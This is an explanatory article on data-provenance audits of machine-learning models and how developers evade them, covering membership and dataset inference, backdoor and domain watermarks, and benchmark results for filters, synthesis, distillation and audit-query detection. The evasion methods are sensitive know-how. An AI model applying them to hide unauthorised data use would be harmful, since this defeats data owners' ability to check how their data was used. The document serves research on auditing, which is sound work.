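# How Data-Provenance Audits of AI Models Are Evaded Before, During and After Training

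## What a data-provenance audit tests

A data-provenance audit tests whether a given dataset was used to train a given machine-learning model. The auditor usually owns the data and can usually examine only the finished model. Researchers also call this dataset auditing, dataset ownership verification or dataset copyright auditing.

Developers seldom disclose what they trained on, and much of it belongs to other people. Some datasets are licensed for academic but not commercial use, and departing employees take others from their companies. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that Clearview AI became the standard example of training on other people's data after press reports in 2020, and that research on auditing grew quickly afterwards. Clearview had gathered more than 3 billion images from public sources to build a face-recognition system. An ordinary watermark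 hidden in a file is little help to auditors because developers release the model but keep the training files private, so auditors have to look for evidence in the model. That evidence is often faint, and a developer who expects an audit can try to make it fainter, which researchers call evasion.

### The parties and the question

The owner releases the protected dataset, whose unauthorised use the audit is meant to detect. The developer trains the suspect model and, in the cases relevant here, wants to hide what data went into it. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on such audits, divides the process into three stages. First, the owner collects and labels the data, then publishes it, possibly after altering it. Next, the developer copies the data and trains a model, using any architecture and any training method. Finally, the owner comes to suspect the model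 and tests it. The owner fully controls the release, sees nothing of the training, and afterwards has only some form of access to the trained model. The test does not cover how the suspicion arises, though a close match between the model's task and the dataset may be enough to raise it.

Formally, an audit is a decision function that takes the dataset *D*, the suspect model *M*, and auxiliary information *I*, such as a secret pattern or a set of withheld examples.

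*A*(*D*, *M*, *I*) = 1 if the developer trained *M* on *D*, wholly or in part, and 0 otherwise.

An audit result of zero means that the test found no trace of the data, which does not prove that the developer didn't train on it. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) defines its test to return either a positive finding or "inconclusive", never a finding of innocence. Benchmarks tend to score a zero as "not trained", which is less sound and benefits developers who evade the audit.

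Audits also differ in how much access to the model they need. In a black-box audit, the data owner submits inputs and sees outputs, as any customer of an online service could. The outputs may be a probability for each possible label or only the most likely label, which gives the owner much less information. In a white-box audit, the owner can also inspect the model's parameters or intermediate calculations. Maini and colleagues imagine both sides handing over their models to a neutral arbitrator, such as a court, for this kind of audit.

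Most of the 27 papers that Du and colleagues tabulate describe methods that need only black-box access. Almost all the papers deal with images, mainly with classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Methods for text, audio and image generators exist, but the basic designs are easiest to follow in a classifier.

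### Traces that ordinary training leaves

Shao and colleagues sort audits by where the evidence comes from. Internal-feature audits look for traces that ordinary training leaves, such as higher confidence on examples seen in training. External-feature audits look for behaviour caused by a mark the owner added to the data before releasing it. The distinction matters because a model's performance depends on the natural content of its training data far more than on the owner's mark.

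The simplest internal-feature audit is membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training set. Shokri and colleagues introduced it in 2017 using shadow models, which the auditor trains on similar data. Because the auditor knows which examples each shadow model was trained on, they can use the models' outputs to train a classifier that separates members from non-members.

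A later version, the likelihood-ratio attack, accounts for how easy each example is, because any competent model is confident about easy examples, even those it was not trained on. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) uses eight models, each trained on about 25,000 of 50,000 data points, with one as the suspect and the other seven as shadow models. For a given image, the auditor fits a normal distribution to the outputs of the shadow models that were not trained on it, then checks how far the suspect model's output departs from that distribution in the direction of membership. Rapid, a membership test from 2024, also accounts for difficulty, by training a small scoring model on both the raw signal and a version corrected for how hard the example is. To audit a whole dataset with any of these methods, the owner can average the scores over all its items.

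It is hard to know what score should count as proof that a model was trained on particular data. *RepoMark* (2025), which concerns models that write computer code, explains that researchers in the laboratory can set the threshold because they know which examples were in the training data. A data owner auditing someone else's model lacks this information, so they have no guarantee about how often the test will flag data that was never used.

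Dataset inference improves on membership inference by pooling weak signals over many examples. Maini and colleagues motivate it with a mathematical model in which each input has some dimensions that determine its label and *D* further dimensions of random noise. A linear classifier trained on *m* such examples fits a little of their noise, so its training examples sit, on average, slightly further on the correct side of the dividing line than fresh examples do. This shift is small compared with the variation between individual examples. The probability of correctly guessing whether a single example was in the training set is therefore only 1 − Φ(−√(*D*/2*m*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it falls towards one half as the training set grows. The pooled test is correct with probability 1 − Φ(−√*D*/2√2), which does not depend on the size of the training set. With 50,000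 training examples and 900 noise dimensions, membership inference does little better than chance, while the pooled test errs with a probability of around 10⁻²⁶.

Real networks are not linear, so the method approximates an example's distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted label changes. Training tends to push this boundary away from the training examples. With white-box access, the owner searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model predict each of the other classes. With black-box access, the owner uses a procedure called Blind Walk, which alters the image step by step in a random direction until the label flips, then records the distance. The owner repeats this thirty times for each image and needs only the model's predicted labels to do so. A small regression model, which the owner has already trained on private and public examples, converts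 the thirty distances into one score. A t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, then checks whether the private examples score differently from the public ones on the suspect model.

On CIFAR-10, using ten private examples and Blind Walk, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ for a model of a different architecture trained from scratch on the owner's data, and 0.675 for an independent model. (A p-value is roughly the probability that a model that never used the data would produce a result this extreme.) In most of the scenarios that Maini and colleagues tried, the owner had to reveal fewer than 50 private examples to make a claim with a false positive rate of at most 1%. Having access only to the model's labels rarely weakened the test, and Blind Walk often beat the white-box search. However, the method requires a set of public examples that differ from the private ones only in whether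 they were used in training, and such a set is not always easy to find.

*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) removes that requirement by having the data owner create the comparison set. For each image *x*, the owner makes two altered versions, *x* + *δ* and *x* − *δ*. The alteration *δ* is small enough that the picture still looks normal. Within that limit, the owner chooses *δ* to make the two versions as different as possible when measured by a feature extractor, a network that converts images into numerical descriptions. The owner then tosses a coin for each image to decide which version to publish, and keeps the other secret.

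At the audit, the owner runs a membership test on both versions in each pair and counts how often the published one gets the higher score. If the developer never used the data, either version is equally likely to score higher, because the owner chose which one to publish by coin toss. This holds for any model and any membership test, so a poor test makes real use harder to detect but does not raise the risk of a false accusation. With 1,000 pairs, the published version should score higher about 500 times if the data was not used. Under a simple binomial test, 527 times is enough for a p-value below 0.05, so an audit can detect use of the data from a bias of less than three percentage points.

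Querying every pair can be expensive, so in the published method the owner draws pairs at random, keeps a running confidence interval for the final count, and stops once the interval's lower end passes a preset threshold. Huang and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the false-detection rate below a level the owner chooses, by default 5%. In their experiments, the marked images made up 10% of the training set, and the audit detected their use in all 20 runs on each of three image collections. It had no false detections in the 20 control runs, where the developer had not used the marked images.

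An audit is less likely to detect an owner's data when it makes up a smaller share of the training set. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which presents a competing method, reports tests of the same audit. Detection stayed at 100% with 1% of the dataset marked, but with 0.1% marked it fell to 20% using full outputs and 5% using labels alone.

### Marks planted before release

External-feature audits depend less on how well a model remembers individual examples. The dataset owner adds a feature that a model will learn from this data and would be very unlikely to learn from any other. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) says the resulting behaviour must be exclusive to the dataset, so that the owner doesn't accuse innocent developers, and subtle, so that developers don't find and remove the marked items.

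Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed one such mark in *Radioactive data* (2020). It works in feature space, the space of numerical descriptions that a network computes from its inputs. For each class of images, the owner picks a random direction *u* and finds small pixel changes that shift the images' features slightly along it. A classifier has a weight vector *w* for each class, which training builds from the features of that class's images. Training on the shifted images therefore moves *w* towards *u*.

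The owner measures how closely the two vectors align by their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Because the owner chose *u* at random, geometry alone determines the distribution of this number for a model that was not trained on the owner's data. In 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a value of 0.2 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The owner combines the tests for all classes into one p-value, and both the original work and *Mendata* (2023), a later attack on it, use a threshold of 0.05.

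In this form, the test requires access to the model's final layer, and the owner must know in advance how the developer will label the images. Du and colleagues, citing Tekgul and Asokan, add that the method is weaker when there are few classes or few images per class.

Backdoor marks are cruder and easier to check. A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint overlaid pattern, and a particular response. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) adapts this known attack for dataset owners. The owner adds the trigger to some of the images, 10% in the paper's experiments, and relabels them with a chosen target label. A model trained on the marked dataset behaves normally on clean images but returns the target label when the trigger appears. The owner then sends the suspect model 100 test images, each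 with and without the trigger, and checks whether the trigger raises the probability of the target label by more than a set margin.

On CIFAR-10, more than 94% of triggered images received the target label, and the marking lowered the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The p-values were 10⁻⁵⁶ or smaller for models trained on the marked data and 1 for independent models. They were also 1 when marked models were queried with the wrong trigger, which shows that the models respond to one secret pattern rather than to patches in general.

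Poison-label marks change the labels of some examples, so anyone who sees a cat labelled "dog" may become suspicious. Clean-label marks leave every label correct, so a marked image looks like any other, but they are harder to make work. The picture's own content already predicts its label, so training gives the trigger little weight. Tang and colleagues address this by disturbing the normal features of a few selected images so that the trigger becomes the more reliable cue. Du and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which poison-label marks are more effective and clean-label marks are better hidden.

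Marks with a target label also leave a security hole in every model trained on the dataset, including those of developers who had permission, because anyone who learns the trigger can force a known wrong answer. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai et al., 2022) makes the wrong answer unpredictable instead. In the poison-label version, the owner gives each triggered image a random label. In the clean-label version, the labels stay correct, and an optimisation procedure alters the images so that a model trained on them spreads its predictions across many labels when given a triggered image. The audit then checks whether the trigger lowers the probability of the true label by more than a set margin. This signal is less distinctive than a target label, so if the suspect model is already inaccurate, its ordinary mistakes can be hard to tell from the planted ones.

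In all these audits, the owner must submit the trigger to the model, which reveals it to whoever operates the model. ZeroMark, a method that Guo and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this practical weakness. As Shao and colleagues describe it, the owner alters ordinary images until they sit on the decision boundary, then uses only the model's output labels to estimate the direction in which its answer changes fastest. In a model with a backdoor, that direction tends to line up with the trigger. The owner can test for this alignment without submitting the trigger.

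The domain watermark, also developed by a team led by Guo, works in the opposite way to a backdoor, identifying a model by its correct answers. The method searches for a "hardly-generalized domain", a way of transforming images that ordinary models cannot classify correctly. The owner then adds visually indistinguishable, correctly labelled changes to the dataset, so that a model trained on it learns to classify the transformed images. Correct answers where other models fail are evidence that a model was trained on the dataset. The watermark does this without giving honest users a harmful backdoor.

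A very good model might pass the same test without having trained on the audited dataset. *Domain Watermark* (2023) concedes that heavy data augmentation, meaning training on many modified copies of each image, could improve performance on these hard cases. It argues that the space of possible transformations is enormous, so a developer who does not know the secret one is unlikely to come close to it. This argument is plausible for today's classifiers, but it gives no bound on the false positive rate.

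### Altering the data and relying on a mark

Much of the literature classifies audits as intrusive or non-intrusive, depending on whether the owner changes the data. This distinction is easy to apply but tells a reader little about how an audit can fail. Data-use auditing, for example, is intrusive because the owner alters every published image. Yet the alteration does not teach the model any special behaviour, such as predicting a target label in response to a trigger. The owner creates two versions of each image only to allow a fair comparison, and the evidence comes from the model's ordinary tendency to memorise its training data. Shao and colleagues therefore classify the method as an internal-feature audit.

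| Audit | Change to the data before release | Evidence the owner measures | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | None | Confidence on individual examples | Internal |
| Dataset inference | None | Distance to the decision boundary, pooled | Internal |
| Data-use auditing | One of two altered versions, picked at random | Membership scores of published against withheld versions | Internal |
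| Radioactive data | Small shift of features in a secret direction | Alignment of the weights with that direction | External |
| Backdoor mark with a target label | Trigger on some images, with or without new labels | Rise in the target label when the trigger appears | External |
| Untargeted mark | Trigger on some images, with random or unchanged labels | Fall in the true label when the trigger appears | External |
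| ZeroMark | Backdoor mark | Direction of change at the decision boundary | External |
| Domain watermark | Small changes, labels correct | Right answers on specially hard images | External |

Stripping out a backdoor trigger destroys the evidence but leaves the useful content of the images in place. To evade data-use auditing, a developer has to deal with memorisation itself, which is closely tied to learning the task. Blurring the images may still weaken the audit because it can erase the difference between the published and withheld versions, but this reduces the contrast the owner measures rather than removing a planted behaviour.

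Zhu and colleagues group audit methods into backdoor watermarks, watermarks that cause no misclassification, and fingerprints that require no change to the data. Their grouping is more useful for judging how much an audit harms licensed users, but grouping methods by where the evidence comes from is more useful for studying evasion.

### From a measurement to a verdict

Every audit produces a number that must be turned into a yes or no answer, and most of the audits above do this with a p-value. The null hypothesis is that the developer did not use the protected dataset. The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the developer is innocent. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05, the owner rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the developer used the data.

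Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the owner's mark ties a trigger to one of them. The owner adds the trigger to 100 test images, spread evenly over the classes, and counts how many the suspect model assigns to the target class. The trigger doesn't affect an unmarked model, which assigns about 10 images to that class, mostly those that belong there. (Shao and colleagues measured 10.01% on an unmarked CIFAR-10 model.) For simplicity, this example treats each image as having an independent one-in-ten chance of being assigned to the target class.

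Now suppose the count is 17. The probability of 17 or more hits from an unmarked model is about 0.02. That is enough to conclude that the developer used the data if the threshold is 0.05, but not if it is 0.01. With 60 hits the probability is about 10⁻³⁴, and the choice of threshold no longer matters. A developer can therefore evade the audit by reducing the planted behaviour to near the background rate, without eliminating it.

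The watermark success rate, here 17% or 60%, is the share of test queries on which the model shows the behaviour the owner chose. Depending on the audit, that behaviour is predicting the target label (for a backdoor that has one), any wrong label (for an untargeted mark) or the correct label (for the domain watermark). A rate of 30% therefore means little without an unmarked model's rate on the same queries.

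Some audits demand more than a departure from that background. Li, Zhu and colleagues require the trigger to raise the probability of the target label by a margin *τ*, and they derive the watermark success rate *W* at which their test succeeds:

√(*m* − 1) · (*W* − *β* − *τ*) > *t* · √(*W* − *W*²)

Here *m* is the number of test images, *β* is an upper limit on the probability that the model gives the target label without the trigger, and *t* is the critical value of the t-distribution for the chosen threshold. With 100 images, a margin of 0.2, a *β* of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.05, *W* has to exceed roughly 38%, so 17 hits would fall well short. *DATABench* treats a watermark success rate below 25% as a sign that the developer did not use the data.

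The size of this margin can determine whether an audit detects the use of the data. Huang and colleagues tested the clean-label untargeted mark on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images marked. They detected the use of the data in 2 of 20 runs at a margin of 0.25 and in 15 of 20 at a margin of 0.20.

The choice of statistical test also matters. One model that Li, Zhu and colleagues trained on a marked subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had a watermark success rate of 83%. Their t-test, which uses the model's output probabilities, gave a p-value of about 10⁻²³. With only the model's labels, they used a rank-based test and got a p-value of 0.016, which is significant at the 0.05 level but not at 0.01. A reader who sees only the second p-value might think the mark is weak.

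Researchers evaluate an audit method by running it on many cases where they already know whether the data was used. The false positive rate is the share of cases where the data was not used that the audit flags anyway, and the true positive rate is the share of cases where it was used that the audit catches. If a data owner runs a test with a 5% false positive rate on 100 models that did not use the data, the owner should expect it to flag about five of them. A stricter threshold reduces that number but misses more models that did use the data.

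The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the trade-off between true and false positives across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case where the data was used scores higher than a randomly chosen case where it was not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC can overstate how well a method supports an accusation, because it includes performance at thresholds that no court would accept. *SpectralCanary* (2026), which audits image generators, therefore also reports the true positive rate at false positive rates of 5% and 1%. Those rates are for single generated images, and a separate test pools 30 images to reach a verdict on the model.

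An audit's p-value is only as trustworthy as its assumptions about how innocent models behave. In data-use auditing, the owner's coin flip guarantees that those assumptions hold, and in radioactive data the random choice of direction does. Backdoor audits have no such guarantee, as Huang and colleagues point out, although their p-values for innocent models have looked reassuring in experiments. Dataset inference has fared worse. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that its black-box version can lead to high-confidence accusations against innocent developers.

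## The three phases and three strategies of evasion

A developer could defeat almost any audit by deploying a model that answers at random, but the model would be useless. Shao and colleagues therefore build usefulness into their definition of evasion. An evasion attack is a procedure *E* that takes the protected dataset *D* and produces a model *M*′ trained on it, such that

*A*(*D*, *M*′, *I*) = 0, where *M*′ = *E*(*D*).

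*M*′ must also have similar utility to a model trained directly on *D*. Utility is how well a model does its intended task, and researchers usually measure it by test accuracy.

Shao and colleagues count an attack as failed if it lowers test accuracy by more than 10%, but they apply this rule inconsistently. They credit one attack, a wavelet filter that smooths the training images, with evading seven of nine audits, although by their own figures it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points in all nine tests.

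Zhu and colleagues set no such limit. Their developer tries to minimise a sum:

error on the task + *α* · strength of the audit's evidence

The weight *α* expresses how much accuracy the developer would give up to escape the audit. An attack that lowers accuracy by 12 points and defeats every audit fails under the first definition, but it may be worthwhile for a developer with a large *α*. The developer cannot calculate this sum because they do not know what test the owner will run, so the formula describes their goal but not a procedure for reaching it.

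Shao and colleagues assume that the developer controls the whole training process, including data preparation, model architecture and training method. They also assume that the developer has a small set of clean data for the same task, which the owner never marked. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this set is 15% of the training images, or about 7,500. Six of the benchmark's 17 attacks need it. The second assumption is generous. Zhu and colleagues point out that even a little clean data can be hard to get, as with medical images of a new COVID-19 variant, and their own attack uses unrelated public images instead.

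### Where the 17 attacks fall

Shao and colleagues first divide attacks by when the developer acts. In the pre-processing phase, the developer alters the data before training. In the training phase, the developer changes how the model learns. In the post-training phase, the developer leaves the model's weights fixed and changes only how the deployed model handles queries.

Evasion methods also fall into three strategies, based on what the developer does to the evidence. Decoupling weakens the link between the model and individual examples. Removal erases the owner's mark or its effect. Detection means recognising audit queries and answering them differently.

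| Strategy | Pre-processing | Training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Data augmentation; data synthesis | Regularisation; DP-SGD | Noise on outputs; noise on intermediate features |
| Removal | Gaussian, median and wavelet filters; autoencoder | Adversarial training; adaptive splitting of the data | Randomised smoothing; reprogramming |
| Detection | None | None | SCALE-UP; two outlier detectors |
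| Number of attacks | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The decoupling attacks all make the training examples stand out less. Data augmentation crops and flips the images, so the model rarely trains on an unaltered original. In data synthesis, the developer trains an image generator on the protected dataset, then trains the classifier on the generator's output. Regularisation penalises large weights, which makes a model less likely to fit the quirks of particular examples, and DP-SGD adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. After training, the developer can also add noise to the model's outputs or intermediate calculations to obscure what the auditor measures.

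Before training, the developer can treat the owner's mark as noise and try to remove it with a filter or an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. During training, the developer can add images altered to fool the model, which teaches it to resist small misleading patterns. They can also repeatedly sort the examples into those that appear clean and those that appear marked, and try to keep the model from learning the mark from the second group. After training, the mark's effect is already in the weights, so the developer can only stop it from showing in the model's answers. Randomised smoothing combines the model's answers to many noisy copies of a query, while reprogramming passes each query through a learned transformation before it reaches the model.

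Detection attacks interfere only with queries that look suspicious. SCALE-UP amplifies a query's pixel values and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually constant, as it tends to when a trigger is present. The outlier detectors look for queries that differ from normal inputs. The developer can then refuse to answer a suspicious query or return a random label.

Two of the 17 attacks, data augmentation and regularisation, have no separate results. Shao and colleagues use both in every run, including the "no attack" baseline, because they strongly affect accuracy. The result tables therefore compare the other 15 attacks with a baseline that already includes some decoupling.

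### Why only planted marks can be removed

A developer can erase a planted trigger, or refuse to answer queries that contain it, in principle without losing accuracy. Internal-feature audits rely on the natural content of the data, which the developer cannot strip out without leaving nothing to train on. Shao and colleagues therefore conclude that, against these audits, the developer can only loosen the link between the model and the particular examples.

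This argument is slightly too strong, because these audits measure memorisation rather than useful content. In the mathematical model behind dataset inference, the evidence comes entirely from random noise, so a developer could destroy it without losing accuracy by training a classifier that ignored the noise. Separating the noise from the useful content is hard in real networks, but only for practical reasons.

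Some planted marks are also harder to separate from the task than a trigger is. Du and colleagues suggest building marks from difficult examples that the model needs for its normal work, so that a developer who filters them out makes the model less accurate.

The strategies describe what an attack is designed to do, though an attack can have other effects. Reprogramming was designed to suppress planted behaviour, but it also defeated three of the benchmark's four internal-feature audits.

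### Other divisions of the process

Du and colleagues also use three stages, which they call data preparation, model training and model deployment. In simplified notation, they write the audit as

*g*(*x*, deploy(train(prepare(*x*)))) → 0 or 1.

The owner tests the model with the original dataset *x*, but the model learned from a prepared version of *x* and may have changed again before deployment. Every stage can widen the gap between the original data and what the deployed model retains of it.

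Du and colleagues separate ordinary operations from adversarial ones. Data augmentation and DP-SGD are ordinary, because developers use them to improve accuracy or protect privacy. Fine-tuning on clean data, adding noise to outputs and Neural Cleanse, a method for finding and removing backdoors, are adversarial. Shao and colleagues count augmentation and DP-SGD as attacks. An auditor who sees only the finished model cannot tell why the developer used either, and it is worse for an audit to fail against routine training than to fail only against a determined opponent. The difference also affects comparisons between the two studies, because the "no attack" baseline of Shao and colleagues includes augmentation and the "ideal" scenario of Du and colleagues does not.

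Zhu and colleagues sort backdoor defences into four stages: cleaning the data before training, robust learning during training, unlearning the backdoor after training, and checking or purifying inputs when the model is in use. The last two stages divide the period after training into changes to the model and changes to its inputs. The scheme has no stage for adding noise to outputs because it began as a list of backdoor defences. *VICTOR* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an audit for video-recognition models, returns to three parts: input preprocessing, training intervention and post-adjustment.

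| Operation | Shao and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting marked examples | Arguably not evasion | A test of how well hidden the mark is | Before training |
| DP-SGD | Training | Training, ordinary | During training |
| Changing the weights of a trained model | No place | Deployment | After training |
| Distillation | No place | Not listed | After training |
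| Noise on outputs | Post-training | Deployment, adversarial | No place |

The scheme's largest gap is that it assumes a model's weights stay fixed after training. It therefore leaves no place for fine-tuning the finished model on other data, pruning it (deleting parts that contribute little) or distilling it (training a new "student" model to imitate its answers). Shao and colleagues leave out pruning because earlier studies found it ineffective, but that reason does not apply to distillation, which Zhu and colleagues used to evade all eleven audits they tested.

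Du and colleagues place fine-tuning and pruning under deployment, but their table of earlier experiments classifies training methods inconsistently. It lists anti-backdoor learning, a training method that resists planted marks, under training for the preprint by Li, Zhu and colleagues but under deployment for the journal version of that preprint.

Distillation is the hardest to assign to a phase, because the student model goes through a full training run of its own. Zhu and colleagues call their method a post-training adjustment. Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation all count as post-training here, because each starts with a model that has already learned from the protected dataset.

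Fine-tuning has two meanings in this literature. As evasion, it means training the model on something else after it has been trained on the protected dataset. In the "fine-tuning scenario" that Shao and colleagues test, the developer takes a model trained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it on the protected dataset itself.

### When an altered copy still counts as the dataset

The detection row of the first table is empty before training because the developer would have to find and delete the marked examples at that stage. Shao and colleagues argue that doing so "arguably achieves data protection", since the model never trains on the protected data.

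This holds only if the marked examples are all the owner wants to protect. Du and colleagues test marking rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and Yuan and colleagues mark as little as 1%. A developer who finds and deletes the marked 1% of a 50,000-image dataset still trains on the other 49,500 images. Shao and colleagues' definition covers partial use, so an audit should still return 1. Du and colleagues mention a stricter rule, under which an owner might claim infringement only if a model used more than, say, 80% of the dataset. This developer would exceed that threshold too.

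Deletion fully protects the owner only when the developer cannot tell which examples are marked and has to discard the whole dataset. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) similarly argues that developers cannot efficiently filter out marked text if they cannot distinguish it from unmarked text.

With data synthesis, it is harder to say whether the developer used the dataset, because the classifier trains on none of the owner's images. Shao and colleagues count synthesis as evasion, which presupposes that the developer did use it. The same question arises for a language model trained on paraphrases and for the student model in Zhu and colleagues' distillation, which they say "has never directly seen" the protected data.

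One answer is that such a model was not trained on the dataset, because a training set is a definite list of items and the dataset's items are not on it. Some audits depend on this narrow view. The method in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) needs examples that the suspect model was certainly not trained on, so the auditor makes them by running the suspect images through an image generator. These variants count as non-members, however closely they resemble images that the model was trained on. On this view, an audit that reports "not used" for a model trained only on synthetic copies is correct, and no evasion has taken place.

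The narrow view makes it very easy to deny that a passage was used, because changing one word turns it into a different item. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) calls near-duplicates "functionally members" and counts a sequence as a member if some training sequence of the same length is within a chosen distance *ε* of it.

Even definitions of training-set membership that match short runs of words leave gaps. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers took the sequences a model had reproduced out of its training data. The model could still complete about 40% of them word for word when the filter removed exact matches, and about 1% when the filter was looser. Near-duplicates explained many of these cases, and simple patterns such as counting explained others. The researchers also showed that a developer could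 exploit the definition by training a model to complete a chosen text that the definition doesn't count as part of the training set.

A definition of membership that only tolerates small differences in wording does not cover a thorough paraphrase, so a broader definition has to refer to meaning or origin. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses the broader definition in its experiments, where the researchers fine-tune models on paraphrases and count the original texts as members.

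Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, make the broad answer formal. They describe an audit as a game with a hidden bit *b*. If *b* = 1, the developer derived the model from the owner's data distribution, whether directly or through paraphrasing or distillation. If *b* = 0, the model comes only from a statistically independent source. The auditor guesses *b*′, and their advantage is

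Pr[*b*′ = 1 | *b* = 1] − Pr[*b*′ = 1 | *b* = 0],

which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In their example, a developer fine-tunes a language model on 7,000 conversations between patients and doctors from an online clinic, then claims to have used only conversations generated by ChatGPT. Paraphrasing the clinic's data first would make that claim harder to disprove, but the model's medical skill would still come from the clinic. They argue that some trace must survive for the same reason: a developer who wants the skill has to preserve much of the data's content and vocabulary.

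The broad answer also has problems. The game concerns a distribution, the general source of the owner's examples, so it does not distinguish a developer who copied the clinic's records from one who lawfully collected different records that look just like them. It is also unclear how much rewriting breaks the connection. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) notes that no watermark can offer strong guarantees against arbitrary rewriting, which can erase any statistical signal.

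Broadening the definition of membership does not fix weak tests either. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) counts texts similar in meaning to the training data as members and finds that someone who can tamper with that data could still push existing tests well below chance. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports that membership tests weaken sharply when the developer trains on paraphrases that keep the original meaning.

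The broader answer is better for judging evasion. Shao and colleagues' procedure *E* starts from the protected dataset, and the utility condition is about whether the developer kept the benefit of having it. A developer who could not have made the synthetic images, the paraphrases or the student model without the owner's data has used that data. The narrow question of whether the model was trained on the exact records still matters for judging a test's accuracy, because many tests check for exact records.

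*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. In some of its experiments, language models were trained on near-copies of a text but not on the text itself. When the near-copies shared much of the text's wording, a membership test classified the exact text as training data 88% of the time. When they were paraphrases with almost no phrases in common with the text, the figure was 10%. Under the narrow definition, the 88% is a false positive rate and the 10% is close to what the test should give. Under the broad definition, the test was right 88% of the time when the wording was similar, but missed 90% of the paraphrased uses.

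## Altering images before training

A developer who alters images before training wants to remove the traces that an audit measures while keeping the content useful for learning the task. Most methods either remove some of that content too or leave some of the traces in place.

Shao and colleagues report the most complete measurements. In their experiments, the owner publishes 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images as the protected dataset and keeps 15% for running audits, and the rest are the developer's clean set. The developer alters the published images and trains a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from scratch. If an audit needs extra models, the owner builds them with the developer's architecture, which favours the owner.

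The table shows the evidence each audit found, with failed audits in bold. A membership score above 0.5 or a p-value below 0.05 counts as detection. Data-use auditing fails if it queries every pair without reaching a verdict, and the domain watermark fails below 25%. Detection of the three backdoor marks depends on the p-value, but the table gives the watermark success rate because it is easier to compare.

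| Audit (measure) | No attack | Gaussian filter | Median filter | Wavelet filter | Autoencoder | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (score) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.49** | 0.59 | **0.47** |
| Rapid (score) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Dataset inference (p-value) | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.36** | **0.08** | 10⁻³ |
| Data-use auditing (share of pairs needed, full outputs) | 17% | 44% | 96% | 22% | 60% | **100%** |
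| Backdoor mark with a target label (success rate) | 100% | 100% | 100% | **20%** | **16%** | 99.96% |
| Untargeted mark, poison-label (success rate) | 87% | 89% | 88% | **29%** | **31%** | 39% |
| Untargeted mark, clean-label (success rate) | 75% | 77% | **33%** | **27%** | 72% | **28%** |
| ZeroMark (p-value) | 10⁻¹³⁷ | 10⁻²¹³ | **0.96** | **1.00** | **1.00** | 10⁻¹²⁶ |
| Domain watermark (success rate) | 67% | 34% | 85% | **23%** | **5%** | **4%** |
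| Change in test accuracy (points) | – | −0.2 to +0.4 | −7 to −18 | −10.5 to −15.5 | −1.2 to −3.3 | −8 to −12 |

### Augmentation

Augmentation, the mildest of these changes, keeps nearly all the content and usually improves accuracy. Random crops and flips reduce how often the model sees exactly the same pixels, which makes them harder to memorise. The model can still learn a pattern that covers the whole picture, because it appears in most of the altered versions.

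Every run in the benchmark used augmentation, so the separate effect of augmentation is unknown. All nine audits detected the data in the "no attack" runs, so ordinary augmentation is not enough to evade them, though it may have weakened them.

### Smoothing filters

A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which softens fine speckle and leaves broad shapes intact. The filter defeated none of the nine audits, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy. Shao and colleagues generally plant marks by blending a faint pattern into the picture, and light averaging leaves much of it in place.

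Some of the evidence did weaken. The domain watermark's success rate halved, and data-use auditing needed 44% of its pairs instead of 17%, which confirms that blurring can weaken this method. Dataset inference weakened more than the table suggests. Its p-value rose from 10⁻²⁵ to 0.02, which still counts as detection. But the same test gave 0.01 in a control run on data the model had never seen, so an owner could not tell a result of 0.02 from a false alarm.

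A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, which deletes isolated dots and thin lines. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a thin line may be a bird's leg, and filtering lowered accuracy by 7 to 18 points. The filter erased the clean-label untargeted mark with a 7-point drop in accuracy. It also defeated ZeroMark, but the drop was almost 17 points, well beyond the benchmark's limit of 10.

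The median filter raised the domain watermark's success rate from 67% to 85%, so the model did better on the owner's specially hard images than on ordinary test images, where it scored 77%. Shao and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps training on smoothed images happens to help the model with the owner's secret transformation.

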